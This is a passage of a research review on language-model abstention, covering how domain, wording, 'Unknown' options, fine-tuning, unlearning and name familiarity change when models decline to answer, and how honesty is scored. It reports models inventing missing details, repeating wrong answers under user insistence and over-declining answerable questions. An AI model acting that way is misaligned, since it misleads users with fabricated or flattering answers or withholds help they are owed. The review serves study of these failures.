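A famous wrong answer can mislead a model, just as a famous subject can. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its correct answer fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 58.7% right when the wrong options were more famous than the correct one, and 67.3% when they were less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.4% and 64.6%.

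Abdallah and colleagues also tested 22 open models on questions where the right choice was "none of the above". The models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time. Abdallah and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward famous names overriding the expression of uncertainty. But the other two options, both obscure, must have received the remaining 55%, or about 27% each on average. The models' tendency to avoid "none of the above" was therefore a larger effect than their tendency to choose famous names.

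Reasoning helps models recall facts, but it may also make their remaining errors harder to notice. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. Althoubi did not train the models to abstain, but a model that abstained when its answers disagreed would be less likely to abstain on the errors that remain after reasoning.

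## Does abstention change with the domain, the wording or the answer format?

A model that abstains only when it would be wrong should treat a question the same way however it is presented, unless the presentation affects whether the model can answer. Presentation often does affect this, since a new domain requires different knowledge and a new wording can help or hinder recall. An instruction to be careful is also a legitimate reason to abstain more. A change in abstention is therefore evidence against the claim that abstention tracks knowledge only if it goes beyond what can be explained by changes in whether the model would have answered correctly and by the extra caution the prompt asks for.

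It also matters whether training or the prompt produced the change in abstention. Most of the relevant experiments varied the prompt on ordinary chat models, and only a few used models trained to abstain.

### Domains and kinds of question

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of abstention across domains. Their test set, Abstain-QA, has 2,900 multiple-choice questions: 1,000 from PopQA about named people and things, 1,000 from MMLU, and 900 new ones about Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that they expected training data to cover poorly. They replaced the right option with a wrong one in half the questions. Every question also has the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". They tested six models, including GPT-4 Turbo, without further training. The published rates imply the following for GPT-4 Turbo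 when the prompt did not encourage it to abstain.

| Questions | Reasoning before answering? | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | No | 91% | 8% | 84% |
| PopQA | Yes | 90% | 9% | 96% |
| MMLU | No | 77% | 2% | 26% |
| MMLU | Yes | 81% | 4% | 39% |
| Carnatic music | No | 48% | 8% | 33% |
| Carnatic music | Yes | 40% | 40% | 67% |

With reasoning, the model declined far more of the answerable questions about Carnatic music. Madhusudhan and colleagues conjectured that this happened because the domain was less familiar to the models. That may be part of the explanation, but an unfamiliar domain was not enough to make GPT-4 Turbo abstain more often without reasoning. It declined only 8% of these questions, the same as on PopQA, even though it got 44% of them wrong, compared with under 1% on PopQA.

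The extra refusals also mostly replaced wrong answers. Reasoning cut wrong answers to the answerable Carnatic questions from 44% to 20%, and right answers from 48% to 40%. If reasoning changed only which questions the model declined, about three-quarters of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers, compared with about half if it had declined at random. Recognizing the domain can't explain this difference, because all the questions come from the same domain. Familiarity with particular scales and terms could still explain it, and reasoning probably changed some of the answers as well.

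The combined option makes results on the unanswerable questions hard to interpret. A model that knows who composed a song should choose "None of the above" with full confidence when that name is missing from the list. GPT-4 Turbo's 84% on PopQA may therefore reflect knowledge of the right answers more than an ability to recognize what it doesn't know.

Abstention isn't always higher in niche domains. *Know Or Not* (2025) reports abstention rates for four knowledge bases in a system that retrieves documents before answering. With a basic prompt and basic retrieval, the system declined 29% of questions in a niche, simple domain, compared with 58% in a general, simple one and 72% in a niche, complex one.

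In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of question instead of subjects. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise, asked for an opinion, left out essential details or concerned events after the model's training. The share that models declined ranged from nearly all on one set of "known unknowns" to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. No model was best throughout, and increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed how often it abstained on average. More accurate models abstained more on mathematics problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since training.

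We would expect abstention to vary less than this if it depended on a single sense of being unable to answer. But the benchmark, like SelfAware, mostly tests whether models recognise flawed questions, and a model could be bad at that and still judge accurately what it remembers.

Training can also make abstention uneven. R-Tuning's models, for example, needlessly declined far more ParaRel questions in new domains than in trained ones. Training in reasoning usually doesn't target abstention, but it reduced abstention in a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, against the chat models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on questions they should have declined.

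The loss extended to mathematics and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. For part of this test, the researchers deleted the information before the final question in ordinary problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing details. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the chat models' answers did, but the reasoning models still ended with a definite answer. Letting s1.1 reason at greater length raised its accuracy on answerable problems, while its abstention stayed level or fell.

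A likely cause is training that rewards only right answers, since a model then gains nothing by declining. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages but fell after the last, which used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Greater knowledge could not have made the incomplete problems answerable, so the training must have changed how readily the models answered. Reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention, however, since Fan and colleagues later found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on.

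### Rewording the question

The obvious way to test the effect of wording is to ask a model the same factual question in several ways and count how often it switches between answering and declining. No published experiment seems to do this with a model trained to abstain on questions it would get wrong, though several studies come close.

*PSF-Med* (2026) measures how often rewording a yes-or-no question about a medical image reverses a model's answer. It excludes replies such as "cannot determine", so it doesn't count switches between answering and abstaining. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) counts switches between accepting and refusing across 10,000 prompts grouped into sets of paraphrases, but it studies refusals of requests that resemble harmful ones. It finds that stricter models are not always less consistent, and that a model's overall refusal rate can hide how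 inconsistent its decisions are. Overall abstention rates could hide similar inconsistency in models trained to abstain.

*REIN*, which rewards a model according to whether any of its sampled answers is right, varied the wording of the reply by telling a trained model to abstain with each of eight phrases. Overall scores for coverage and hallucination each moved by only about a point, so the trained behavior was not tied to one stock phrase. Overall scores can stay stable even when results on individual questions change, which is why *Know2Guess* (2026) compares standard, compact and other prompt formats question by question.

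### What a paraphrase test has to allow for

A paraphrase can change the answer as well as the decision to give one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) offers a useful way to handle this. It sets a threshold ε between 0.5 and 1 and sorts facts by the probability that the model gives the right answer:

- The knowledge is prompt-agnostic if the probability is above ε for every wording.
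- It is prompt-sensitive if the probability is above ε for some wordings but not others.
- It is unanswerable for that model if the probability is below ε for every wording.

A model that tracked its errors would answer every wording of a prompt-agnostic question and decline every wording of an unanswerable one. For a prompt-sensitive question, it could reasonably answer one wording and decline another. Declining both may also be reasonable. *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know* (2023) treats contradictory answers to equivalent questions as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact at all. Anyone testing abstention has to choose between these standards before counting any switch between answering and declining as a mistake.

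Models also change their decisions when the prompt stays the same. *AgentAbstain* (2026) repeated the same tests of whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out. The outcome varied across three runs on 16% of these tasks for GPT-5.5 and 37% for Kimi K2.5, and across two runs on 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Suppose that a model changes its decision about whether to answer on 8% of 1,000 factual questions when it sees the same wording twice, and on 15% when it sees a paraphrase. The extra 7 points could be a reaction to wording alone, or the paraphrase could have changed which questions the model gets right. Researchers can check by making the model answer both versions. Suppose the paraphrase changes whether it is right on 100 questions. If 78 of the 150 switches fall on those 100, and the model declines the version it would get wrong, 72 switches remain among the other 900.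 That is 8%, the same rate as with identical wording, so the model has tracked its errors well. If the switches are instead spread evenly, 135 fall on the other 900, a rate of 15%, and wording has affected abstention even where it didn't affect correctness.

The two versions must also ask for the same thing, which can be hard to ensure. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used five versions of each message challenging a model's answer. One version led models to abandon the answer without giving another in 0.9% of cases, while three others did so in 25% to 30%. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider. Depending on the model, 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals were objections to the message itself, such as a model pointing out that it has no friends after a user said that the model's friends disagreed. Counting these objections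 as abstentions would wrongly treat them as admissions of ignorance.

### Indirect evidence from conversations

Changing the conversation around a question can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open-weight models difficult questions without documents and kept the questions each model got wrong. They then asked these questions again with a fixed set of passages and added the model's own wrong answer to the conversation. They presented it as the assistant's hesitant guess, as the assistant's confident answer, or as a claim that the user was certain of and wanted confirmed.

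In the most relevant condition, the models received passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. They almost never answered correctly, so a model that tracked its errors would have abstained nearly every time, whatever the conversation contained. Yet a confident earlier answer reduced Gemma-4-31B's abstention rate by 32 percentage points compared with no earlier answer. An insistent user hardly changed Gemma's rate but raised GPT-OSS 120B's by 41 points and Qwen3.5's by 21. Nemotron almost never abstained in any version of the conversation.

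Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. When the conversation included a confident wrong answer, Gemma still abstained on 190 of these but repeated the wrong answer on 160. Gemma had produced that answer itself without any evidence, so seeing it again gave the model no new reason to believe it.

A user's insistence on a wrong answer could also make a model abstain needlessly. When the passages contained the correct answer, such insistence lowered GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%.

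These changes are much more than paraphrases, because they add a claim and, in the insistent version, a request to confirm it. If a model replies that it can't confirm the claim, that counts as abstaining, even though the reply answers a slightly different question. Pagadala and colleagues also changed the speaker and the wording together and took only one response per condition. Their analysis of abstention was exploratory. The results show that abstention in these models depends on more than whether the model would have answered correctly, but they don't show how a neutral rewording would affect it. Pagadala and colleagues did not specially train any of the four models to abstain.

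### Adding an "Unknown" option

Answer format has received more direct attention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems that asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. Every problem had a definite answer. The models answered once with only "true" and "false" as options and once with "Unknown" added. When "Unknown" was available, they chose it on 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The researchers call this abstention inflation.

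They argue that the option itself triggers abstention. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean") changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, and moving the option changed it by at most 4.1. When the models retried the problems they had declined, this time without the extra option, they got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That last figure still shows some selectivity. Accuracy on all the problems was about 79%, so the problems the models declined were harder than average. Together with the abstention rate, these figures imply that the models declined roughly 57% of the problems they would have got wrong and 29% of those they would have got right, a selectivity of about 28 points. Some of the right answers were also lucky guesses. The choice of random words may also reflect uncertainty. One model wrote that it was choosing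 "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which is a sensible use of an otherwise meaningless option.

Adding an "Unknown" option also changes the logic problem. With only two options, the model can assume that the premises determine the answer, but with "Unknown" available it has to consider that they might not, and "Unknown" is the correct label for some problems in the original datasets. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models cited the problem rather than their own ability in 94.6% to 100% of cases. The researchers treat this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model would also give this explanation if it had wrongly concluded that the premises were insufficient.

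The researchers' controls show that the models' use of the option depended on the problem. The models chose it much more often when the correct label was "Unknown". In three repeats of the test, they declined 66% of the affected problems every time, compared with the 8% expected if the choices had been independent. Abstention also rose with the number of steps in the proof, although it could exceed 20% even for problems with one to three steps.

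Ling and colleagues compared base versions of Gemma 4 with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests, at four sizes. At the two smaller sizes, the tuned versions were more accurate and also chose "Unknown" more often. At 26 and 31 billion parameters, the difference in abstention largely disappeared. The researchers suggest that tuning teaches a model to respond the same way to problems nobody could solve and problems that are too hard for the model.

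Adding "Unknown" as an answer option had little effect on factual questions. On MMLU and on sets of four-option science and medical questions, the models declined only 0.2% to 2.5% of questions, and accuracy changed by less than 3 points. A large effect on true-or-false logic problems therefore doesn't imply a large one on questions answered from memory.

Outside logic, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on groups of questions about long texts. The researchers removed two of the five answers in each group, which left some questions without a right answer. Listing a "none" option made every model give fewer false answers but made ten of the eleven decline more questions that did have a right answer, so an abstention rate is hard to interpret without knowing the answer format.

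### Learning to take the option

Training can make the effect of an abstention option far more extreme. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B, a small chat model, on about 52,000 ordinary instructions mixed with a few examples of abstention from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions ask which of two people did something when the text gives no way to tell, and the correct response is the letter of the "unknown" option.

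Rath then gave the trained models 2,376 school science questions, with and without a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", which was never correct.

| Training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, fifth option added | Chose the fifth option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% abstention examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
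| 7% abstention examples | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5%, each paired with an answerable version | 75% | 55% | 36% |

Rath calls this abstention-option capture. The models still knew the science. The one trained on 7% abstention examples could answer three-quarters of the questions without an option to abstain. Once that option was added, it declined more than nine in ten of those questions, assuming its underlying answers stayed the same. Pairing each unanswerable training question with a closely matched answerable one, to teach the model when to answer, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

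Results from further versions of the model suggest that the answer format cued abstention. On a harder set of science questions, a model trained on 5% abstention examples in mixed formats chose the "unknown" option 5% of the time, slightly less than the original model. A model trained on only 0.5% abstention examples, all with lettered options, chose it 39% of the time. Training on pairs of responses in which the "unknown" letter was preferred raised the rate to 87%.

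Unlike in abstention training, the examples here depended on whether a text identified a person, not on whether the model would have been wrong, so nothing in them rewarded self-knowledge. The models were also very small, and one that Rath had not trained, SmolLM2-360M, chose the option on 93% of the harder science questions. The experiment shows that a model can easily learn a format instead of a reason to abstain, but it doesn't show that labels based on a model's own errors would have the same result.

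A similar mismatch appears in larger trained models. Trust-Align trains models to abstain whenever the documents in the prompt don't state the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested these models on questions they were also allowed to answer from memory. The 3-billion-parameter version declined 395 answerable questions, although the model it was trained from got 43% of them right. Other systems averaged 66% on the declined questions and 69% on all the answerable ones, so the declined questions were not unusually hard. The model seems to have kept abstaining when the documents lacked the answer, even though the new task also allowed answers from memory.

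### Changing or removing the instruction

An instruction to be cautious can make a model decline more questions without changing which ones it finds hardest, and that is compatible with abstention tracking what the model knows. When Madhusudhan and colleagues added a warning about the consequences of wrong answers, the share of answerable PopQA questions that Mistral 7B declined rose from 9% to 50%. The share of unanswerable ones it declined rose from 51% to 97%, so the gap between the two rates changed only slightly, from 42 to 47 percentage points. Pan and colleagues' cautious prompts had a similar effect.

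Removing the instruction had a larger effect in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. In its main experiments, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B were trained with 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Training made both models much better at refusing unanswerable questions. On unsolvable mathematics problems, for example, Qwen3-4B improved from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%.

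In a separate run, only half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. The researchers then tested the model without that instruction, and it refused none of the unanswerable questions. They concluded that its refusals depended on the instruction and recommended that developers include one in practice.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model tries during training. If the model almost never refused without the instruction, it would seldom have been rewarded for doing so, and it would have learned to use the instruction as a cue for refusing. In that case, training it on some examples of uninstructed refusals before reinforcement learning might have prevented the failure.

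The published account of this experiment doesn't give the number of questions, the refusal rate of the same model with the instruction restored, or any result for answerable questions. The test also used questions that nobody could answer, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model abstains when it lacks a fact. The instruction may switch abstention on while something else determines which questions the model declines, so a model that depends on the instruction could still judge well what to decline when the instruction is present. Testing this would require asking factual questions with and without the instruction, and also forcing the model to answer them to see which refusals were justified.

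## When a model's knowledge changes, does its abstention follow?

Most of the tests so far compare questions that can differ in wording, difficulty and the fame of their subjects, as well as in whether the model knows the answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a fact, or removing one, and then repeating the same question. Every surface cue stays the same, so any change in abstention must come from a change in the model.

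However, teaching a model a fact about a person also makes the name more familiar, and training on answers can make the model more willing to answer any question. The test therefore has to include questions about facts the model was not taught.

### What to compare

Suppose a model declines every question about two invented people, Anna Velk and Tomas Brill. Researchers then teach it only where Velk was born.

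| If abstention depends on | Velk's birthplace (taught) | Velk's university (not taught) | Brill's birthplace (not taught) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| Entity familiarity | Answers | Answers | Declines |
| Would-be correctness | Answers | Declines | Declines |

The question about Velk's university best tests whether abstention tracks knowledge or familiarity, because the name is now familiar but the model still hasn't learned the answer. If the model also starts answering questions about Brill, training has weakened its abstention in general.

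With many people and facts, researchers can separate these effects by comparing how often the model declines after training:

name effect = (share declined, untaught people) − (share declined, untaught facts about taught people)

fact effect = (share declined, untaught facts about taught people) − (share declined, taught facts)

For example, a model might decline 90% of each kind of question before training. Afterwards, it might decline 60% of questions about untaught people, 30% of those about untaught facts about taught people, and 5% of those about taught facts. The first 30-point drop would be a general effect of training, the next 30 points would come from the familiar name, and the last 25 would come from knowing the fact.

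The facts also need to be unrelated. A model that learns someone was born in Warsaw can make a good guess at their nationality, so it could reasonably stop abstaining on that question too.

### New facts can damage old ones

After training, researchers also have to measure again which questions the model would answer correctly if it didn't abstain, because learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-M on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it had never produced in repeated tries. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. When half the facts were unknown, accuracy on questions not used in training peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8%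 once the model had learned all the training examples.

In a small further experiment, they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% throughout, so the damage came from teaching the model unfamiliar answers rather than from including unfamiliar questions.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested a model on invented people with four attributes each and found a possible mechanism. When all the training facts of one type, such as university majors, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The model also paid less attention to the person's name. Adding some known facts late in training largely reversed both effects. These tests measured accuracy rather than abstention, but they show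 that teaching a model new facts can change whether it should abstain on others.

### How fine-tuning erodes abstention

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, measured the effect on abstention directly. They used chat versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which initially declined questions about unknown things. They fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of new facts: 20 invented business contracts, 200 invented authors, or news from the first half of 2025. They then asked the models 187 questions about unrelated invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq". Human judges counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted a lack of knowledge and referred to the question's content.

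| Training method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA (trains a few added weights) | 0% | 13% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| R-Tuning | 1% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 7% |
| Replay (mixes in examples of abstention) | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

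All the methods taught the new facts almost perfectly. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model stopped abstaining on things it still knew nothing about, so its abstention had not followed its knowledge. The change is also hard to explain simply by familiarity, because the names hadn't become more common in the training data.

One possibility is that fine-tuning distorted how the model internally represents familiarity. When Shen and colleagues plotted Llama's activations, known and invented facts were clearly separate before fine-tuning but overlapped afterwards. The plots show only a few dimensions, so a usable difference may have survived in others. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model trained on invented biographies gave wrong answers about people it had never seen, but was less confident in them than in its answers about people it had seen. The other possibility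 is that the model learned to answer unfamiliar questions by default, as Kang and colleagues described, since nearly all the training questions were unfamiliar and came with answers.

### What SEAT's two changes do

SEAT makes two changes to fine-tuning. The first is sparse updating, which freezes most of the model's parameters, chosen at random, so that training disturbs the rest of its behavior less. Freezing 80% worked best. The second is entity perturbation. For each training example, SEAT makes a copy in which a random invented name replaces the subject, and penalizes the model if its response to this copy moves away from the original model's response:

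total loss = loss on the new facts + γ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model, on the renamed copies)

KL measures how much the two models' predictions differ, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues set γ to 1. They tested each change separately on Llama after training it on the contracts.

| Sparse updates | Entity perturbation | Questions about invented things declined |
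|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 63% |
| Yes | No | 81% |
| Yes | Yes | 95% |

With sparse updates alone, freezing the parameters most important for abstention, instead of random ones, raised the result to about 90%. With entity perturbation added, the choice of which parameters to freeze made almost no difference.

The SEAT models still answered well-known factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, with an average score of 0.99. They also responded to more than the form of the question. After training on the contracts, the SEAT version of Llama declined to give the delivery address in a contract between two other invented companies, although its training data contained similar questions. The ordinary and sparsely updated versions each made up an address.

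However, entity perturbation teaches the model to treat names in the training data differently from other names. A model could satisfy this objective and still answer every question about a contract it had been trained on, including questions about clauses it had never seen. Shen and colleagues tested invented concepts and untaught entities, but not untaught facts about taught entities, so SEAT's high scores could result from abstention based on familiarity.

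### Setting familiarity by repetition

An earlier method, Prereq-Tune, gives researchers much more control over what the model knows. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) added two sets of weights to Llama 3 8B. One set, the knowledge module, learned facts about invented people and things, with each fact worded in several ways. The other, the skill module, then learned how to respond while the knowledge module stayed fixed. Researchers could swap knowledge modules without changing the skill module.

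The model's answers followed these swaps closely. One knowledge module described an invented person, Mira Telka, as an astrophysicist, and another described her as an architect. On questions about such invented people, the model's answer matched the current module about 95% of the time. With neither module, it matched the first version 16% of the time and the second 5%. Liu and colleagues did not measure abstention in this test.

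They did use swaps to train abstention. For each question, they left the relevant fact out of one knowledge module and trained the skill module to say "I don't know" when that module was in use. With other modules, the correct response was to answer the same question. Surface cues in the question therefore couldn't predict when to abstain, whereas they can in R-Tuning.

They then removed the knowledge modules and compared the model with an R-Tuning-style baseline.

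| | Baseline | Prereq-Tune |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, of questions the model knew | 35.5% | 33.6% |
| Declined, of questions it did not know | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Selectivity (points) | 49.8 | 52.0 |

Prereq-Tune improved selectivity by only about two points. This might suggest that the baseline didn't rely heavily on surface cues, but both methods could have taught the model to rely on familiarity. If leaving out a fact also removes most mentions of its subject's name, the name's familiarity predicts when to abstain just as well as knowledge of the fact does.

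Liu and colleagues also varied the number of paraphrases to create three levels of familiarity. They trained the model to answer plainly when a fact had many paraphrases, to begin with "I think it might be" when it had fewer, and to say "I don't know" when it had the fewest or none. On questions about real subjects, the model's responses were generally more certain when the subject's Wikipedia page had more views. So a habit learned from invented facts carried over to real ones, but page views measure a subject's fame, not the accuracy of the answers. Each paraphrase repeated both the name and the fact. To separate their effects, researchers would have to keep the number of mentions of the name fixed and vary how many of them state the fact.

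The biography experiments come closer to doing this. One knowledge module might contain only a person's birth year and another only their birthplace, and the skill module learned to write biographies containing only the available facts. The name appeared in both modules, so the model couldn't work out which facts to include just by recognizing it. In biographies of 183 real people, 45% of Prereq-Tune's claims were correct, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning. Prereq-Tune made fewer claims on average (16.0 against 20.8), but it also did better when Liu and colleagues compared models that made similar numbers of claims. The result suggests training can make a model more sensitive to individual facts, although leaving a detail out of a biography is easier than declining a direct question about it.

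### Untaught details about taught events

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of the telling case in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They invented detailed events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and a football World Cup, and taught three chat models 542 facts about them. They then asked 258 questions that the models should decline. Some were about other future events, and others were about details of the taught events that the training data left out, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane.

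| Model | Declined before training | After training on event data only | After adding general training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 69% | 83% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 72% | 75% |

With the general data added, the models correctly answered 65% to 79% of the questions about the new facts. Llama and Gemma therefore learned many new facts without abstaining less on this test, but Olmo abstained less.

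The published scores combine the two kinds of question, so they don't show whether a model did well on unknown events but badly on the missing details. The training data also contained many examples of abstention, including refusals to give highly specific details about known things, so a model could have learned to decline any question that asked for unusual precision, which is a surface cue. A stronger test would withhold ordinary facts about some typhoons from training, such as location or wind speed, and teach the same kinds of fact about others.

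### Removing knowledge

Researchers can also run the test in reverse by removing knowledge from a model (unlearning). *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that a chat model that doesn't hallucinate will refuse a question once it no longer knows the answer, so refusal should indicate that the removal worked.

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that models often don't refuse questions after unlearning removes the relevant knowledge. They tested nine unlearning methods on questions about hazardous biology, using Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. One method, RMU, pushes the model's activations for texts on the topic toward a random direction. It removed the knowledge effectively, but the model went on answering. They also checked whether refusals were stable by asking the model if it was really sure that it didn't know.

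| Model | Declined at first | Declined and maintained it when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| After RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| After RMU and training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| After RMU and ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa, the paper's own method, moves the model's activations for the forgotten topic toward a direction associated with refusal. This made refusals more stable, but because ReVa ties refusal directly to the topic, the result doesn't show that the model was responding to its missing knowledge.

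The opposite failure also occurred in a model trained only to say "I don't know" about the topic. It often declined open-ended questions but still chose many correct answers in multiple-choice tests. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the same two problems in models that process images as well as text, and uses separate training objectives for forgetting and refusing.

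After unlearning with some other methods, models often chose an "I don't know" option, but they chose it about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the models chose this option about 20% of the time with either text, the rate expected by chance.

These results show that losing knowledge doesn't automatically produce abstention. They provide little evidence about whether trained abstention tracks knowledge, because the original model almost never declined these questions. Gu and colleagues also removed a whole topic, whereas a precise test would remove one fact about a person and leave the model's other knowledge of that person intact.

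### Experiments still missing

No published study appears to have removed a single fact this way from a model trained to abstain on its own errors and tested whether the model then declined only the question about that fact. None appears to report the telling case separately for ordinary facts either.

No experiment seems to have also taught a model a name without any facts and then measured abstention. Researchers could do this by training a model on texts that often mention an invented person but reveal nothing about them. If abstention tracked knowledge, the model would continue to decline questions about that person. Further training can change how models represent familiarity. Brzezinka found that additional training on Polish text strengthened the correlation between a familiarity measure and the popularity of Polish subjects, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in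 another. But neither model refused questions, so the study couldn't show whether abstention changed too.

Prereq-Tune's knowledge modules would work well for testing whether a model abstains when it knows something about a person but not the fact asked for. Researchers could load a module that contains only the person's birth year, ask for the birthplace, and then repeat the question with a module that contains both.

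## Is abstaining by familiarity honest?

Researchers often describe abstention training as a way to make models more honest. That description may not fit a model that says "I don't know" mainly because a name is unfamiliar. Whether it fits depends on what honesty requires beyond giving few wrong answers, and people's judgments of what they know are a useful comparison.

### Reliability, calibration and honesty

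A reliable model gives few wrong answers. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) notes that honesty is hard to define and evaluate, and aims for reliability instead, which it treats as a combination of helpfulness and truthfulness. Reliability doesn't depend on how a model decides what to decline. A model that declined every question on a fixed list of difficult topics could be very reliable without using any information about itself.

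A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy over many answers. Honesty is a match between what a model says and the model's own state. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, imagine a model whose training texts all said that Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. The model would be wrong but honest if it named Lincoln. If it named George Washington only because the user seemed to expect that, it would be dishonest, even though the answer is correct. Researchers usually assess calibration against the facts, so a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest.

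According to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), the most widely accepted definitions of honesty require a model to be aware of what it knows and doesn't know (self-knowledge) and to put that into words (self-expression). An older, weaker definition requires only that a model not say things it doesn't believe. A model that abstains by familiarity could meet the weaker definition and still have poor self-knowledge.

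### How researchers score honesty

Yang and colleagues take their definition from a saying of Confucius: an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits it when it doesn't know. They can't observe knowledge directly, so they use correct answers as a stand-in. They then compare a model's responses before and after training:

honesty score = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Prudence is the share of questions the model now declines among those it didn't answer correctly before training and hasn't since learned to answer. Over-conservativeness is the share it now declines among those it used to get right. Prudence minus over-conservativeness is selectivity, so the honesty score equals the AUROC of a yes-or-no decision and has the same blind spot. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the obscurity rule and the tracking model would both score 90%.

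Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, after sampling ten answers to each. In the simplest method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. By that standard, an "honest" model should answer a question it gets wrong nine times out of ten. A better method, Multisample, used all ten samples. If three were right, the training data contained the question three times with a right answer and seven times with "I don't know".

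| Method and test | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, TriviaQA | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know", TriviaQA | 34% | 13% | 61% |
| Simplest training method, TriviaQA | 48% | 10% | 69% |
| Multisample, TriviaQA | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Multisample, Non-AmbigQA (new questions) | 65% | 24% | 70% |

The Multisample model also declined 86% of 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which it could not have seen, and only 9% of 1,000 questions whose answers it very probably knew. Yang and colleagues conclude that their models had learned to respond to what they knew rather than taking a shortcut specific to TriviaQA. The results are evidence against such a shortcut, but a rule based on familiarity could also have passed both tests, because the papers were all unfamiliar and the model itself had written the questions it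 was expected to know. Non-AmbigQA is harder for a familiarity rule because its questions vary more, and selectivity there fell from 52 points to 40.

Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BeHonest*, use self-knowledge as one of three parts of a broader honesty test, alongside not deceiving and giving consistent answers. They measure it with three rates:

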